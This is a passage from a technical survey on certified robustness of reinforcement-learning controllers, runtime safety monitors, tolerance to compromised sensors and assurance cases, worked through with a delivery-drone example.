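A network's lowest and highest outputs are usually unknown, so Wu and colleagues estimate them from a sample of states. The estimated range may be too narrow, so they also clip the network's output to it. The formula is then valid for the clipped network, so the engineer must deploy that version.

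They offer three bounds on the total reward. The simplest uses a limit on how fast the mean reward can change as the perturbation grows, and it is very loose. For a reward of 0 or 1 with mean 0.95 and a total budget of σ, it certifies a mean of 0.15, while policy smoothing certifies 0.74. A bound on percentiles does better. With the same budget, it guarantees that the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the reward without an attack.

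The third bound comes from a tree search. At each state, the radii determine which actions an attack of size ε could cause, and the algorithm follows every such action to the end of the episode and reports the lowest total reward. Because the search covers every sequence of actions the attack could cause, its bound also holds against attackers who adapt, although *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) says that CROP handles only those who don't. The search requires a deterministic simulation, and the tree can grow very quickly. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million branches.

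Wu and colleagues applied these certificates to policies trained with nine methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a highway-driving simulation. No method was best in all four environments. In Freeway, policies tolerated noise up to σ = 1.0, and a method that trains against worst-case perturbations had the largest certified radii. In Pong, suitable noise levels were only σ = 0.01 to 0.03, and the tree search certified a non-zero reward only for small attacks. The radii in Pong also varied as the ball moved, so an attacker who waits for the right moment may need a smaller perturbation. For the most robust policies, the tree search's lower bound on reward often equalled the reward under an actual attack.

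Mu and colleagues replaced the thresholds of policy smoothing with an optimisation problem. They measure how far an attack can move the distribution of whole episodes, then find the lowest mean reward among all distributions within that distance. This extends the certificates to attacks bounded in ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute changes) and to attackers who replace a limited number of the policy's actions. With 10,000 episodes and 99% confidence, their bounds for ℓ2 attacks were higher than policy smoothing's at larger attack budgets, especially in Freeway, but the advantage shrank as σ grew.

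The improvement they present as theoretical is probably statistical. Suppose the engineer knew the exact distribution of rewards without an attack. In a one-step game whose reward falls steadily as one coordinate of the noise rises, an attack along that coordinate lowers the mean reward to exactly the value given by the threshold formula. No valid method that uses only the rewards can therefore certify a higher mean reward against an ℓ2 attack, so any gain must come from how the methods handle a finite number of episodes and thresholds.

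### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes two obstacles to using certified policies in practice. The certified reward drops quickly to zero as the budget grows, and it is much lower than the reward the same policy earns without added noise. To make policies easier to certify, the paper's training method widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, which increases the radius $r$. Adding this goal directly to ordinary training made the network overestimate its values, so the method trains a second network in the usual way and makes the first one imitate its choices. The certified mean reward was up to twice that of earlier training methods. The method requires a finite list of actions, so it doesn't suit a controller that sets thrust continuously.

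Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a quantity that gives more weight to bad episodes,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \quad \text{with } \beta < 0.$$

For β = −5, a policy that earns 1 point in 95% of episodes and nothing in the rest scores 0.58 instead of its average, 0.95. In CartPole, a lunar-landing game and a machine-replacement problem, training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, particularly at large budgets. Too much risk aversion made the policies overcautious and lowered the bounds again. In the landing game, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budgets ranged up to 1, or 20 standard deviations. If 0.05 is also the smoothing level, the formula for success probabilities certifies practically nothing at the largest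 budgets.

Their derivation assumes that the attacker falsifies only the first reading. This is harmless for ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets because, by Kumar's theorem, spreading the attack over the episode cannot make the worst case worse. They also state the result for other norms, where the assumption can fail. Under an ℓ4 budget, for example, an attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly over 100 scalar readings can achieve an ℓ2 length about three times as large as by perturbing only one.

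Engineers may avoid smoothing altogether because the added noise lowers performance. In the baseline test of *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), where robots must reach their goals with no attack, smoothing with σ = 0.10 lowered the success rate to about 65% for every training method. At that rate, Kumar's formula gives a certified success probability of only 27% at $B = \sigma$. The paper therefore recommends deploying the policy without smoothing, and reports the certificate only as a check on how smoothly the trained policy responds.

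That use of the certificate is candid, but it leaves the deployed policy with no guarantee. Suppose a drone at 0.74 m has to brake, and its policy brakes whenever the reading is at most 0.75 m. Without noise it always brakes, but an attack that adds 2 cm to the reading stops it from ever braking. With smoothing noise of 10 cm, the probability of braking is 54%, and the same attack lowers it only to 46%. The small change in the smoothed policy therefore doesn't rule out an abrupt failure of the unsmoothed one.

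### Physical attacks on sensors

A budget of $B = \sigma$ allows only small perturbations. If the drone's controller adds noise with $\sigma = 10$ cm to each of 100 height readings, the attacker can falsify one reading by 10 cm or all of them by 1 cm. A constant offset is one of the simplest sensor faults, but making the drone appear 10 cm too high throughout the descent takes a budget of 1 m, or $10\sigma$, at which the certified probability is practically zero.

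For cameras the mismatch is greater. Suppose σ = 0.03, the top of the suitable range in Pong, refers to a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with 256 levels. A budget of σ then lets the attacker change 58 of the 7,056 pixels by one level each, in one frame of the episode. Turning a single pixel from black to white costs 33σ. A sticker that does this to 10 × 10 pixels costs 333σ, and replacing the frame with an old one can cost far more. The replayed frame may look perfectly normal, but its distance from the true frame puts it outside the certificate. (Estimating the state from the sensors that still work is a different defence, which the next section covers.)

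The norm also combines quantities with different units. Cartpole's readings contain a position, a speed, an angle and a rate of rotation, and a single budget treats an error of 0.1 metres the same as one of 0.1 radians. An engineer can rescale the readings so that equal numbers represent equally plausible attacks, but the proof doesn't determine the right scale. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments with policies that use several past frames, the attacker could alter a frame only when it first arrived, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who can edit the controller's memory.

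### Reward, safety and the simulator

A certified mean reward can hide crashes, just as a regret bound can. Kumar's theorem avoids this problem if the engineer defines success as an episode without any safety violation, judged by the true state instead of the readings. She then needs a very high success rate without an attack. The test-flight formula gives the number of flawless test episodes for 95% confidence:

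| Safety under attack | No attacker | $B = \sigma$ | $B = 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | about 6,800 | about 395,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 139,000 | about 17 million |

Numbers like these are feasible only in simulation. The theorem allows any dynamics, but it assumes they are the same in operation as in the tests. The budget $B$ doesn't cover a gust that the simulator lacks. If real wind lowers the unattacked success rate from 95% to 85%, the probability that the theorem guarantees at $B = \sigma$ falls from 0.74 to 0.51, but the certificate computed in simulation still gives 0.74.

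## Monitoring whether a guarantee still holds during operation

The certificate in the last example couldn't reflect the real wind because its calculation used no data from later flights. To detect a mismatch like this, an engineer has to compare the guarantee's assumptions with data from operation. An empty uncertainty set can signal that an assumption has failed, but only if the disturbances have a hard bound. When disturbances are random, a single bad step is weak evidence, so the engineer has to combine evidence from many steps while limiting false alarms.

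### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that gives every state a danger score. It has to meet three conditions:

1. $B(x) \ge 0$ for every state.
2. $B(x) \ge 1$ for every state outside the safe region.
3. From every state in the safe region, the expected score at the next step is no higher than the current score.

The system then stays safe for ever with probability at least $1 - B(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the starting state. If the score starts at 0.04 and never rises on average, it can reach 1 with probability at most 0.04, since a higher probability would by itself push the average above 0.04. (The control barrier function in the section on conformal margins runs the other way, with positive values inside the safe region.)

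*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu et al., 2026) gives a small example. Each step multiplies the state $x$ by $1 - x^2$ and by a random factor $0.5 + 1.5\,\xi$, with $\xi$ drawn afresh from the uniform distribution between −1 and 1. States between −1 and 1 are safe. The function $B(x) = x^2$ is a valid certificate because the random factor has an average square of exactly 1, so the expected next value of $B$ is $x^2(1-x^2)^2$, which is never above $x^2$ for safe states. Since $B(0.2) = 0.04$, a system that starts at 0.2 stays safe with probability at least 96%.

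Now suppose that wear changes the 1.5 to 1.7. The average square rises to 1.21, and the expected score increases wherever $|x|$ is below about 0.30. This violates the third condition, so the 96% guarantee is no longer proven. The system is still safe, because even with the larger factor no step can take it beyond 0.85, so a broken certificate does not by itself show that a system is unsafe.

A learned certificate can also be wrong from the start, because engineers usually train $B$ as a neural network on sampled states, and the third condition may fail at states they never sampled. *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2021) accounts for some changes in advance by training stability certificates against bounded perturbations of the dynamics, but a larger change still invalidates the certificate.

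### A score that stays valid at all times

An ordinary 5% test, repeated after every reading, will eventually reject even a true assumption. A monitor runs continuously, so it needs an anytime-valid test, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

The usual construction resembles gambling. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that the assumption is false. If the assumption is true, every bet is fair or unfavourable. The money after $t$ steps, $M_t$, is then an e-process: it is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time chosen without knowledge of the future. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that

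$$P\big(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}\big) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as it has $1/\alpha$. If this happened with probability above $\alpha$, its expected money would exceed the 1 it started with, which fair bets don't allow. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the monitor raises an alarm when its money has grown a hundredfold.

To test a barrier certificate, Cao and colleagues bet on the change in the danger score:

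$$M_{t+1} = M_t\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big).$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ may depend on everything observed so far, but not on the next state. It must lie between 0 and $1/B(x_t)$ so that the money can't become negative. If the third condition holds, the bracket is zero or negative on average, so Ville's inequality limits false alarms. This requires no model of the system, and it holds even if the disturbances depend on each other or an adversary chooses them, as long as the expected score never rises, whatever has happened before.

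The largest permitted stake, $1/B(x_t)$, makes $M_t$ equal to $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$. This "direct" monitor is valid but often useless. At α = 0.05, it raises an alarm only when the score $B$ has grown twentyfold, so a run that starts at $B = 0.05$ triggers the alarm only when the score reaches 1, the value that marks the unsafe region.

Cao and colleagues therefore adapt the stake to recent changes in the score. They divide the sum of these changes by the sum of their squares, giving older changes less weight, and bet nothing when the first sum is negative. The money then stays constant while the score falls and grows quickly once the score rises steadily.

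### What the barrier monitor detected

In simulation they drew 1,000 starting states for each system and ran each of them 1,000 times for 400 steps, with α = 5%. With a constant alarm threshold, the results were:

| System | Certificate | Highest alarm rate of any start, direct | Highest alarm rate of any start, adaptive | Starts with alarm rate above 5%, direct | Starts with alarm rate above 5%, adaptive |
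|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional example | valid | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator | valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator with added disturbance | invalid | 100% | 92.0% | 18.1% | 82.1% |
| Learned controller and certificate | invalid | 69.4% | 96.3% | 24.0% | 79.0% |

The false-alarm guarantee held in both valid cases. In the invalid cases, the adaptive monitor reacted from many more starting states, but it was slow. When the added disturbance began at step 100, the evidence typically stayed just above the threshold from about step 300. For the learned certificate, which was invalid from the start, the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold. No run of 100 steps produced an alarm.

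Alarms were an unreliable sign of danger. About 47% of the runs with the added disturbance raised an alarm, although none left the safe region. With the learned controller, 42.9% of the runs became unsafe. Stopping each run at its alarm reduced this to 22.7%, so more than half of the runs that would have become unsafe still did.

(These two results come from a stricter threshold, which began at about 1,090 and fell to 20 by the last step. A threshold of this shape suppresses alarms from brief early fluctuations and keeps the 5% guarantee, but it delays detection.)

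A more realistic test used a pre-trained model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. In a simulator, Cao and colleagues gave it three household tasks and injected faults, such as rotated motion commands or a constant force on the hand. Without a monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With a monitor whose alarm locked the joints, the arm left the workspace in 19. The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault.

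In runs where the arm left the workspace after an alarm, the alarm came a median of 52 steps (2.6 seconds) before the exit. In some other runs, the arm left after only 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger an alarm.

The reduction from 83 unsafe runs to 19 came with a weaker guarantee. The threshold in this test rose from about 3.7 to 10, which by the paper's formula allows false alarms in up to 27% of episodes, compared with 10% for a constant threshold of 10. The constant threshold left 40 unsafe runs, and one that started high left 65. Cao and colleagues prove that no fixed threshold schedule can be below $1/\alpha$ at any step and still keep the false-alarm probability within α for every possible e-process, so an engineer who wants earlier alarms has to accept more false ones.

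The guarantee also applies to only one episode at a time. Over 100 independent episodes at α = 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm can exceed 99%. Dividing α by 100 keeps that probability to at most 5%, but raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000. The logarithm of the threshold becomes about two and a half times as large, so alarms take about two and a half times as long.

### Monitoring a violation rate

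A deployed system may have no barrier certificate, only a claim that violations are rare. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor such a claim directly. After each decision, the engineer records a loss $z_t$ between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car came too close to a pedestrian and 0 otherwise. The claim is that the expected loss given the past never exceeds ε, and the monitor bets against it:

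$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda_i(z_i - \varepsilon)\big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_i < 1/\varepsilon.$$

If the claim is true, Ville's inequality again limits the probability of a false alarm to α. This holds even if the losses are dependent and conditions shift suddenly, gradually or repeatedly, so the monitor needs a much weaker assumption than the exchangeability that conformal prediction requires. But the monitor must receive every loss, and an unrecorded near miss contributes no evidence.

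They tested the method on image classifiers and on data from a decaying naval gas turbine, with ε and α both at 10%. Among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee, the product above reacted fastest. An average of the losses so far reacted even faster but raised too many false alarms. All the methods had to collect 100 observations before they could raise an alarm, so the experiments don't show how they would handle a failure in the first few moments.

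The absence of an alarm doesn't confirm the claim. To support it, the engineer would have to reverse the bet and use factors of $1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - z)$. For ε = 1%, the largest permitted stake multiplies the money by 1/0.99 at each flawless step, so it reaches 20 after 299 steps. This matches the number of flawless test flights in the first section, and here too the conclusion extends to future flights only if conditions stay as they were during the test.

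### How long an alarm takes

Suppose the certified violation rate is 1%, the true rate has risen to 5%, and α = 0.01. The best stake against exactly this alternative is λ = 4.04. Each violation then multiplies the money by 5, and each safe step multiplies it by 0.96. The average gain per step in the logarithm is

$$0.05\ln 5 + 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.99} \approx 0.041.$$

The alarm needs $\ln 100 = 4.6$, which takes roughly 110 steps. By then five or six violations have occurred. (The true average is slightly higher, because the money rises in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold.) Other violation rates give very different delays, even if the engineer knows the new rate and chooses the best stake for it:

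| True violation rate | Average gain per step | Approximate steps to an alarm | Violations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0039 | 1,180 | 24 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 110 | 5 or 6 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 11 | 2 |

So a system that has become twice as dangerous as certified can run for more than a thousand steps before the monitor reacts. Lowering α to 0.001 in the 5% case increases the delay from 110 steps to about 170.

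A late change takes longer to detect. If the monitor uses λ = 4.04 from the beginning and the violation rate is 1% for the first 1,000 steps, the logarithm of its money falls to about −25. After the rate rises to 5%, the monitor must first win back this money, so the alarm takes roughly 700 steps instead of 110. The worst-case delay that Timans and colleagues derive also grows with the time before the change. Their stake reduces the problem because it drops to zero while the average loss is below ε. They also base the stake only on recent observations, which speeds up the reaction but gives a few misleading losses more influence.

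The stated detection guarantee is that the monitor will eventually detect a risk that stays above ε from some point on. This requires the excess over ε to stay clear of zero, because a system whose excess shrinks fast enough produces records too similar to those of a valid system to tell apart. The guarantee also sets no time limit for detection. The false-alarm guarantee covers every system that satisfies the claim, but it doesn't show that the monitor can detect violations, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet it. Detection power depends on how far, how long and how visibly a particular system violates the claim.

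A monitor that accumulates evidence gives little protection against an adversary who needs to succeed only once. In the 5% example, one violation raises the money from 1 to 5, far below the threshold of 100, and even three violations are enough only if they come close together. A single well-timed gust can drive a drone into the floor before there is enough evidence to trigger an alarm, and a lower threshold would mainly produce alarms caused by bad luck. A barrier monitor has some advantage because the danger score can rise before the first violation, but the robot arm's fastest exits show that this advantage may also be too small.

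Monitoring is therefore most useful against changes that persist, such as wear, a new payload or a repeated attack. For a sudden attack, the controller needs a margin already in place when the attack begins.

### When the monitor's own readings are false

Both monitors depend on correct input. If someone falsifies the sensor readings, the barrier monitor calculates $B$ along the reported path, and its guarantee does not apply to the real one. The monitor may then raise a false alarm or miss a failure. In the robot-arm experiment, the barrier used 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including object positions. A real robot would have to estimate many of these, and Cao and colleagues leave systems with incomplete observations to future work.

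More sensors can help, but how much also depends on what they measure. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state. If a drone's state consists of its height and vertical speed, an altimeter is enough to make it observable because successive heights reveal the speed, but a speed sensor alone is not, because the same speeds are consistent with any starting height.

An engineer can recover the state despite $s$ compromised sensors only if the system remains observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed, a condition called $2s$-sparse observability. This assumes that the model is linear and known, that the measurements have no noise, and that the engineer knows $s$ but not which sensors are compromised.

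The factor of two arises because two explanations of the same record can each involve a different set of false sensors. Suppose two states could both have produced the record, each with at most $s$ false sensors. Then at most $2s$ sensors are false under one explanation or the other, and both states must produce the same readings at the remaining sensors. If those remaining sensors determine the state, the two states are the same. Without this condition, a false state can fit the record as well as the true one, much as a false model fitted the recorded motion perfectly in the sign-flip example.

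A drone with three altimeters can therefore tolerate false readings from one of them, and a drone with five can tolerate false readings from two. A drone with two altimeters and ten speed sensors cannot tolerate even one false sensor, because removing both altimeters leaves its height unknown.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies this condition to a monitor that decides when to take control from a learned policy. The simulated system is a ring of six mobile-network cells, and the state is how far each cell's traffic is from its target. Six sensor channels carry phone reports, which the phones' owners may falsify, and two carry counts made inside the base stations. A valid signature shows who sent a report but not whether it is true, so signatures don't prevent falsified reports.

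The theorem concerns a monitor that switches to a safe fallback only after the state has left a permitted region. Without measurement noise or reaction delay, the monitor keeps the system safe against $s$ compromised channels if the system is $2s$-sparse observable. This condition is also necessary if the learned policy can drive the system into states that the remaining sensors can't distinguish.

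Unlike adversarial errors, random errors have rates that an engineer can put into a risk calculation. If two altimeters each err by more than 10 cm with probability 1%, independently, both do so with probability 0.01%, and averaging many readings reduces the error further. But when an adversary makes a safe and an unsafe state produce identical records, there is no rate to estimate, and more data, quieter sensors or a faster computer won't help. The guarantee holds up to the limit on the number of compromised sensors and can fail completely beyond it.

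The ring tolerated one compromised channel. Al-Eryani compared several monitors in simulations with two compromised channels. One monitor picked a single state from those consistent with the record. In the worst case it never switched to the fallback, and the load reached 53 times the overload limit. Another considered every state consistent with the record and switched when any of them was outside the permitted region, which kept the peak load at 58% of the limit.

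This more cautious monitor remains safe even without sparse observability, because the true state is always among those it considers, provided that no more than $s$ sensors are compromised. The price is unnecessary switching. If the total measurement noise over the observation period is at most $\bar v$, two states that fit the same record can differ by at most $2\bar v/\gamma$ in the quantities relevant to safety. Here γ measures how strongly the readings respond to a difference in those quantities after the removal of the worst $2s$ sensors. To avoid unnecessary switching, the engineer needs

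$$\frac{2\bar v}{\gamma} \le \tau - \tau_0,$$

where $\tau_0$ is the deviation up to which the learned policy should be able to run and τ is the deviation at which the monitor switches. With γ = 0.913, $\tau_0$ = 0.2 and τ = 0.3, noise of 0.03 gives a possible difference of 0.066, which fits into the gap of 0.1. Noise of 0.1 gives 0.22, which doesn't.

An engineer can make a system tolerate more compromised sensors by restricting the requirement to what safety depends on, or by adding measurements that an attacker can't influence. When safety depended only on the total load, the ring tolerated three compromised channels instead of one. Adding a third trusted counter made it possible to determine the state without the phones, so all six phone channels could be false at once.

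Al-Eryani's evidence is a proof and simulations of an idealised linear network, whose equations the monitor is given. A learned model adds another source of error. On a model fitted to data, an error of less than 1% changed the calculated number of compromised sensors the system could tolerate by a factor of three, while γ changed by only about 1%. An engineer who claims that a system "tolerates three compromised sensors" should therefore also state the smallest γ they accept.

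### What a fallback controller needs

An alarm prevents harm only if it triggers an effective response. A robot arm can reasonably respond by locking its joints, but a drone that stopped its motors in mid-air would fall. The drone needs a second controller, with its own safety proof, that takes over while recovery is still possible.

Al-Eryani distinguishes the safe region from the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can bring the system back without a violation. The drone from the first section, sinking at 2 m/s in a downdraught of 1 newton, needs 0.67 m to stop. At a height of 0.5 m it is still in the safe region, but no controller can stop it before it hits the floor. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback before the system leaves the recoverable region.

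Every delay raises the height at which the drone must switch. If the state estimate is 0.2 seconds old and the switch takes another 0.1 seconds, the drone falls a further 0.6 m and has to switch at 1.27 m, or higher if the learned controller speeds up the descent in the meantime. In Al-Eryani's simulation, the cautious monitor lost the safe region when it used a slightly outdated estimate without projecting it to the present. A statistical alarm is far slower. At ten steps per second, the 110 steps in the earlier example take 11 seconds, during which a drone sinking at 2 m/s would fall 22 m.

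Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the learned policy, since otherwise it can't undo what the policy did. In one of the simulated networks, a deviation could grow by a factor of 1.48 per step, so a fallback has to reduce the load by at least 0.48 per step to hold it at the overload limit of 1. With a weaker fallback, the recoverable region is smaller than the safe region.

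The fallback must also use information that the attack hasn't corrupted. If it relies on the same false altimeter reading as the learned controller, the drone will still brake at the wrong height after the switch. The fallback must be acceptable to the operator for long periods, because an adversary who can push the state to the switching point can force the switch repeatedly. The system then stays safe but does less of the work the learned controller was meant to do.

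## Using a theorem in a safety claim for a deployed system

Suppose the drone from the earlier examples will deliver parcels over a town. The operator has a monitor, a fallback and a safety theorem for the learned controller, and the aviation authority wants to know whether together they make the drone safe enough. Engineers usually answer with an assurance case (or safety case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment.

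In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) build an assurance case from claims, evidence and reasoning steps. They hold each step to the standard of a proof, so the lower claims together must imply the one above. For example, an engineer who divides the risk by hazard must also justify a "side-claim" that her list of hazards is complete.

### A short case for a delivery drone

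The top claim might be that "on all its deliveries in the first year, the drone stays inside its flight corridor, with a load of up to 2 kg, on the mapped routes and in forecast winds below 10 m/s." The limits belong in the claim because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out, no system is dependable under all conditions.

Suppose a theorem proves this claim with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is one in a million, provided that five assumptions hold. The numbers are invented, but the assumptions are of the kinds that earlier sections needed:

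| Assumption | Evidence | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outside forces accelerate the drone by at most 3 m/s² | Wind measurements on the routes, flight logs | Switch to a fallback built for stronger gusts, then land |
| Nobody altered the data behind the model | Readings signed at the sensor, a second data set from separate instruments | Ground the fleet and refit the model |
| At most one of three position sources is false | Jamming and spoofing trials | Descend using the camera and motion sensors |
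| Load, motors and battery match those in the data | Weighing and inspection before take-off | Refuse take-off |
| The software computes what the proof describes | Code verification, independent recalculation | Return to the previous version |

Runtime alarms trigger some of the responses in the last column. Each response has to work when the assumption beside it is false. For example, a fallback designed for the same 3 m/s² would fail along with the main controller.

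The theorem covers only the drone's path. The safety argument needs a separate branch to address whether the battery can catch fire or whether a crane stands in the corridor.

Other methods need other assumptions. For a Gaussian process band, the first column would include the unknown RKHS norm. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the prior knowledge that each family of learning methods requires, a useful starting point for that column. Their table lists no built-in guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, so the engineer has to add one, for instance by smoothing the policy.

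*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing assumptions into "contracts" between components. A camera module's contract would list the light and weather conditions in which the module's output is reliable. Outside those conditions, the module would report "unknown" so that the controller doesn't use a guess as a measurement.

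The evidence for the wind limit is easy to misread. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what was measured from what the engineer wants to conclude, and illustrate the difference with American aircraft in the Second World War. Returning planes had the fewest bullet holes per square foot in their engines. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the engines, because planes hit there had not come back. Drone logs can similarly leave out the strongest winds if records are lost along with the drones that flew in them, or if the operator cancelled flights on the windiest days.

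### Adding the doubt to δ

Let $A$ be the event that all the assumptions are true. By the law of total probability,

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = P(\text{unsafe} \mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A) \le \delta + P(\text{not } A).$$

The theorem limits the first term to δ. It doesn't apply when an assumption is false, so for those cases the bound uses the worst case, that the drone is certainly unsafe.

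Suppose the operator thinks there is a 1% chance that the limit of 3 m/s² is wrong and has no doubt about anything else. With δ at one in a million, the bound is 0.000001 + 0.01, or 1.0001%. She can therefore claim only that the risk is at most about 1%, which is ten thousand times the δ in the theorem. A theorem with δ at one in a billion would lower the bound only to 1.0000001%, whereas a wind study that halved her doubt would roughly halve the bound.

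The sum combines two kinds of probability. δ comes from the randomness in the data or the flights, and the 1% is a judgement. Adding them makes sense if she uses δ as her own degree of belief. That is reasonable before the data arrive, but less so afterwards if the data look odd.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, derive almost the same bound for equipment that acts on demand, such as a reactor's shutdown system. Suppose an expert is confident with probability $1-x$ that the chance of failure per demand is at most $y$, and is unwilling to state anything more. In the worst case the system always fails if it is worse than $y$, so the overall chance of failure can be as high as

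$$x + y - xy.$$

The aim was to test an argument engineers had used informally, that if they are fairly confident of one failure in 10,000 demands, they can safely treat one in 1,000 as certain. By the formula, this works only if they are at least 99.91% confident.

The software protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. During licensing in the early 1990s, the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. The regulators accepted this less demanding target, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence. A drone operator can similarly add a parachute so that safety depends less on the controller.

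It may be too harsh to assume that a false assumption always leads to an accident. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) includes the probability of a catastrophe given that the safety argument is flawed. In its example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the chance that the report's argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the total risk is just over one in a million.

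If only one in 20 violations of the wind limit pushed the drone out of its corridor, the 1% would likewise shrink to 0.05%. But the operator would need evidence for that fraction, for example from flights in artificial gusts above the limit. For deliberate attacks, it is wiser to assume that every violation takes the drone out of its corridor, because an attacker who exceeds the limit is probably trying to cause an accident.

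### How large the doubt should be

If the operator has a 1% doubt about each of the five assumptions, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 5%. (It would be 4.9% if the doubts were independent, but 5% is a valid upper bound either way.) To support an overall risk of one in a thousand, the operator would need to be about 99.98% sure of each assumption. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds the same problem in part of a safety case for an advanced AI model. For 95% overall confidence, every claim needs at least 95% confidence, and if one is exactly at 95%, all the others have to be certain.

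The proof can also be wrong. Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those in the underlying theory, the model of the particular system and the calculations. They cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and regard this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. Learned control has flaws of this kind too. For example, Scholten and Günnemann's voting method relies on a calculation that treats dependent votes as independent.

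An influential analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the risk of one kind of catastrophe below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Two researchers found a gap in the argument after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

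Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks, doubt about an argument can push the estimate up or down, and the two effects cancel out. But when an argument gives a risk of one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate.

A second safety argument helps if it can still hold when the first fails. Suppose the operator estimates a 1% chance that the controller's proof fails and a 1% chance that the parachute fails. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.01%. But if half of each 1% comes from the possible failure of an altimeter that both systems use, the chance of both is at least 0.5%, fifty times as high. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power.

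Experts can also underestimate what their own doubt implies. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 safety specialists to judge a safety function in a nuclear case study. Three had strong doubts. The main group was about 90% confident that the function would fail in fewer than 1% of demands. But when the researchers averaged over the group's uncertainty, they got an expected failure probability of about 1%, at the limit, because the group's remaining 10% of belief was on much higher failure probabilities.

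### Can doubt about an attacker be a probability?

Weather records give the operator some basis for a 1% doubt about gusts, but she has much less basis for such a figure about an attacker. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) explain why methods for estimating reliability do not carry over easily to security. Those methods assume a fairly stable mix of operating conditions, but the mix keeps changing when an attacker abandons what has failed and tries something else. It may also be impossible to list all attacks in advance, since attackers look for ones nobody has thought of. Finally, operating time does not measure exposure to attack, because a system can run for years without anyone attacking it.

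One alternative proposal is to measure the attacker's effort in money, time and skill. The operator would then estimate the probability that the drone withstands an attack made with a given amount of effort. This estimate doesn't cover how much effort attackers will actually spend.

Littlewood and colleagues defend the use of probability for deliberate attacks, understood as a degree of belief. To the system's owner, a new kind of attack and a rare natural event look much the same, since both are inputs she did not foresee. The attacker assigns a different probability to the same event, because she knows her plan but not all of the system's weaknesses. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some software experts once considered reliability figures for programs meaningless, because a program always fails in the same circumstances, but the uncertainty was about which circumstances would arise.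 They see a similar reluctance in the claim that an attacker's intent rules out probability.

The comparison shows that an operator may assign such a probability, but not that her number is reliable. An attacker who reads in a published safety case that the limit is 3 m/s² may be more likely to push harder than that, whereas publication doesn't affect the weather. A cheap new jamming device could also suddenly make the number obsolete.

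Combining doubts about an assurance argument is difficult even without attackers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 methods for calculating confidence in such an argument. Graydon and Holloway slightly changed the methods' own examples and showed that every method could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check the logic of the argument first, and assess its probability only if the logic holds.

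For the drone, leaving doubt about the attacker's strength out of the sum is more honest. The operator can claim a bound of δ plus her doubts about ordinary assumptions "against anyone who can add up to 3 m/s² and falsify one position source". She then describes separately what keeps stronger attackers away and who judged how likely they are. If the authority insists on a single figure, she can give a range. If her doubt about the attacker's strength is between 0.1% and 10%, the overall bound covers about the same range, and the authority can see that the decision depends almost entirely on security judgement.

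### What test flights add

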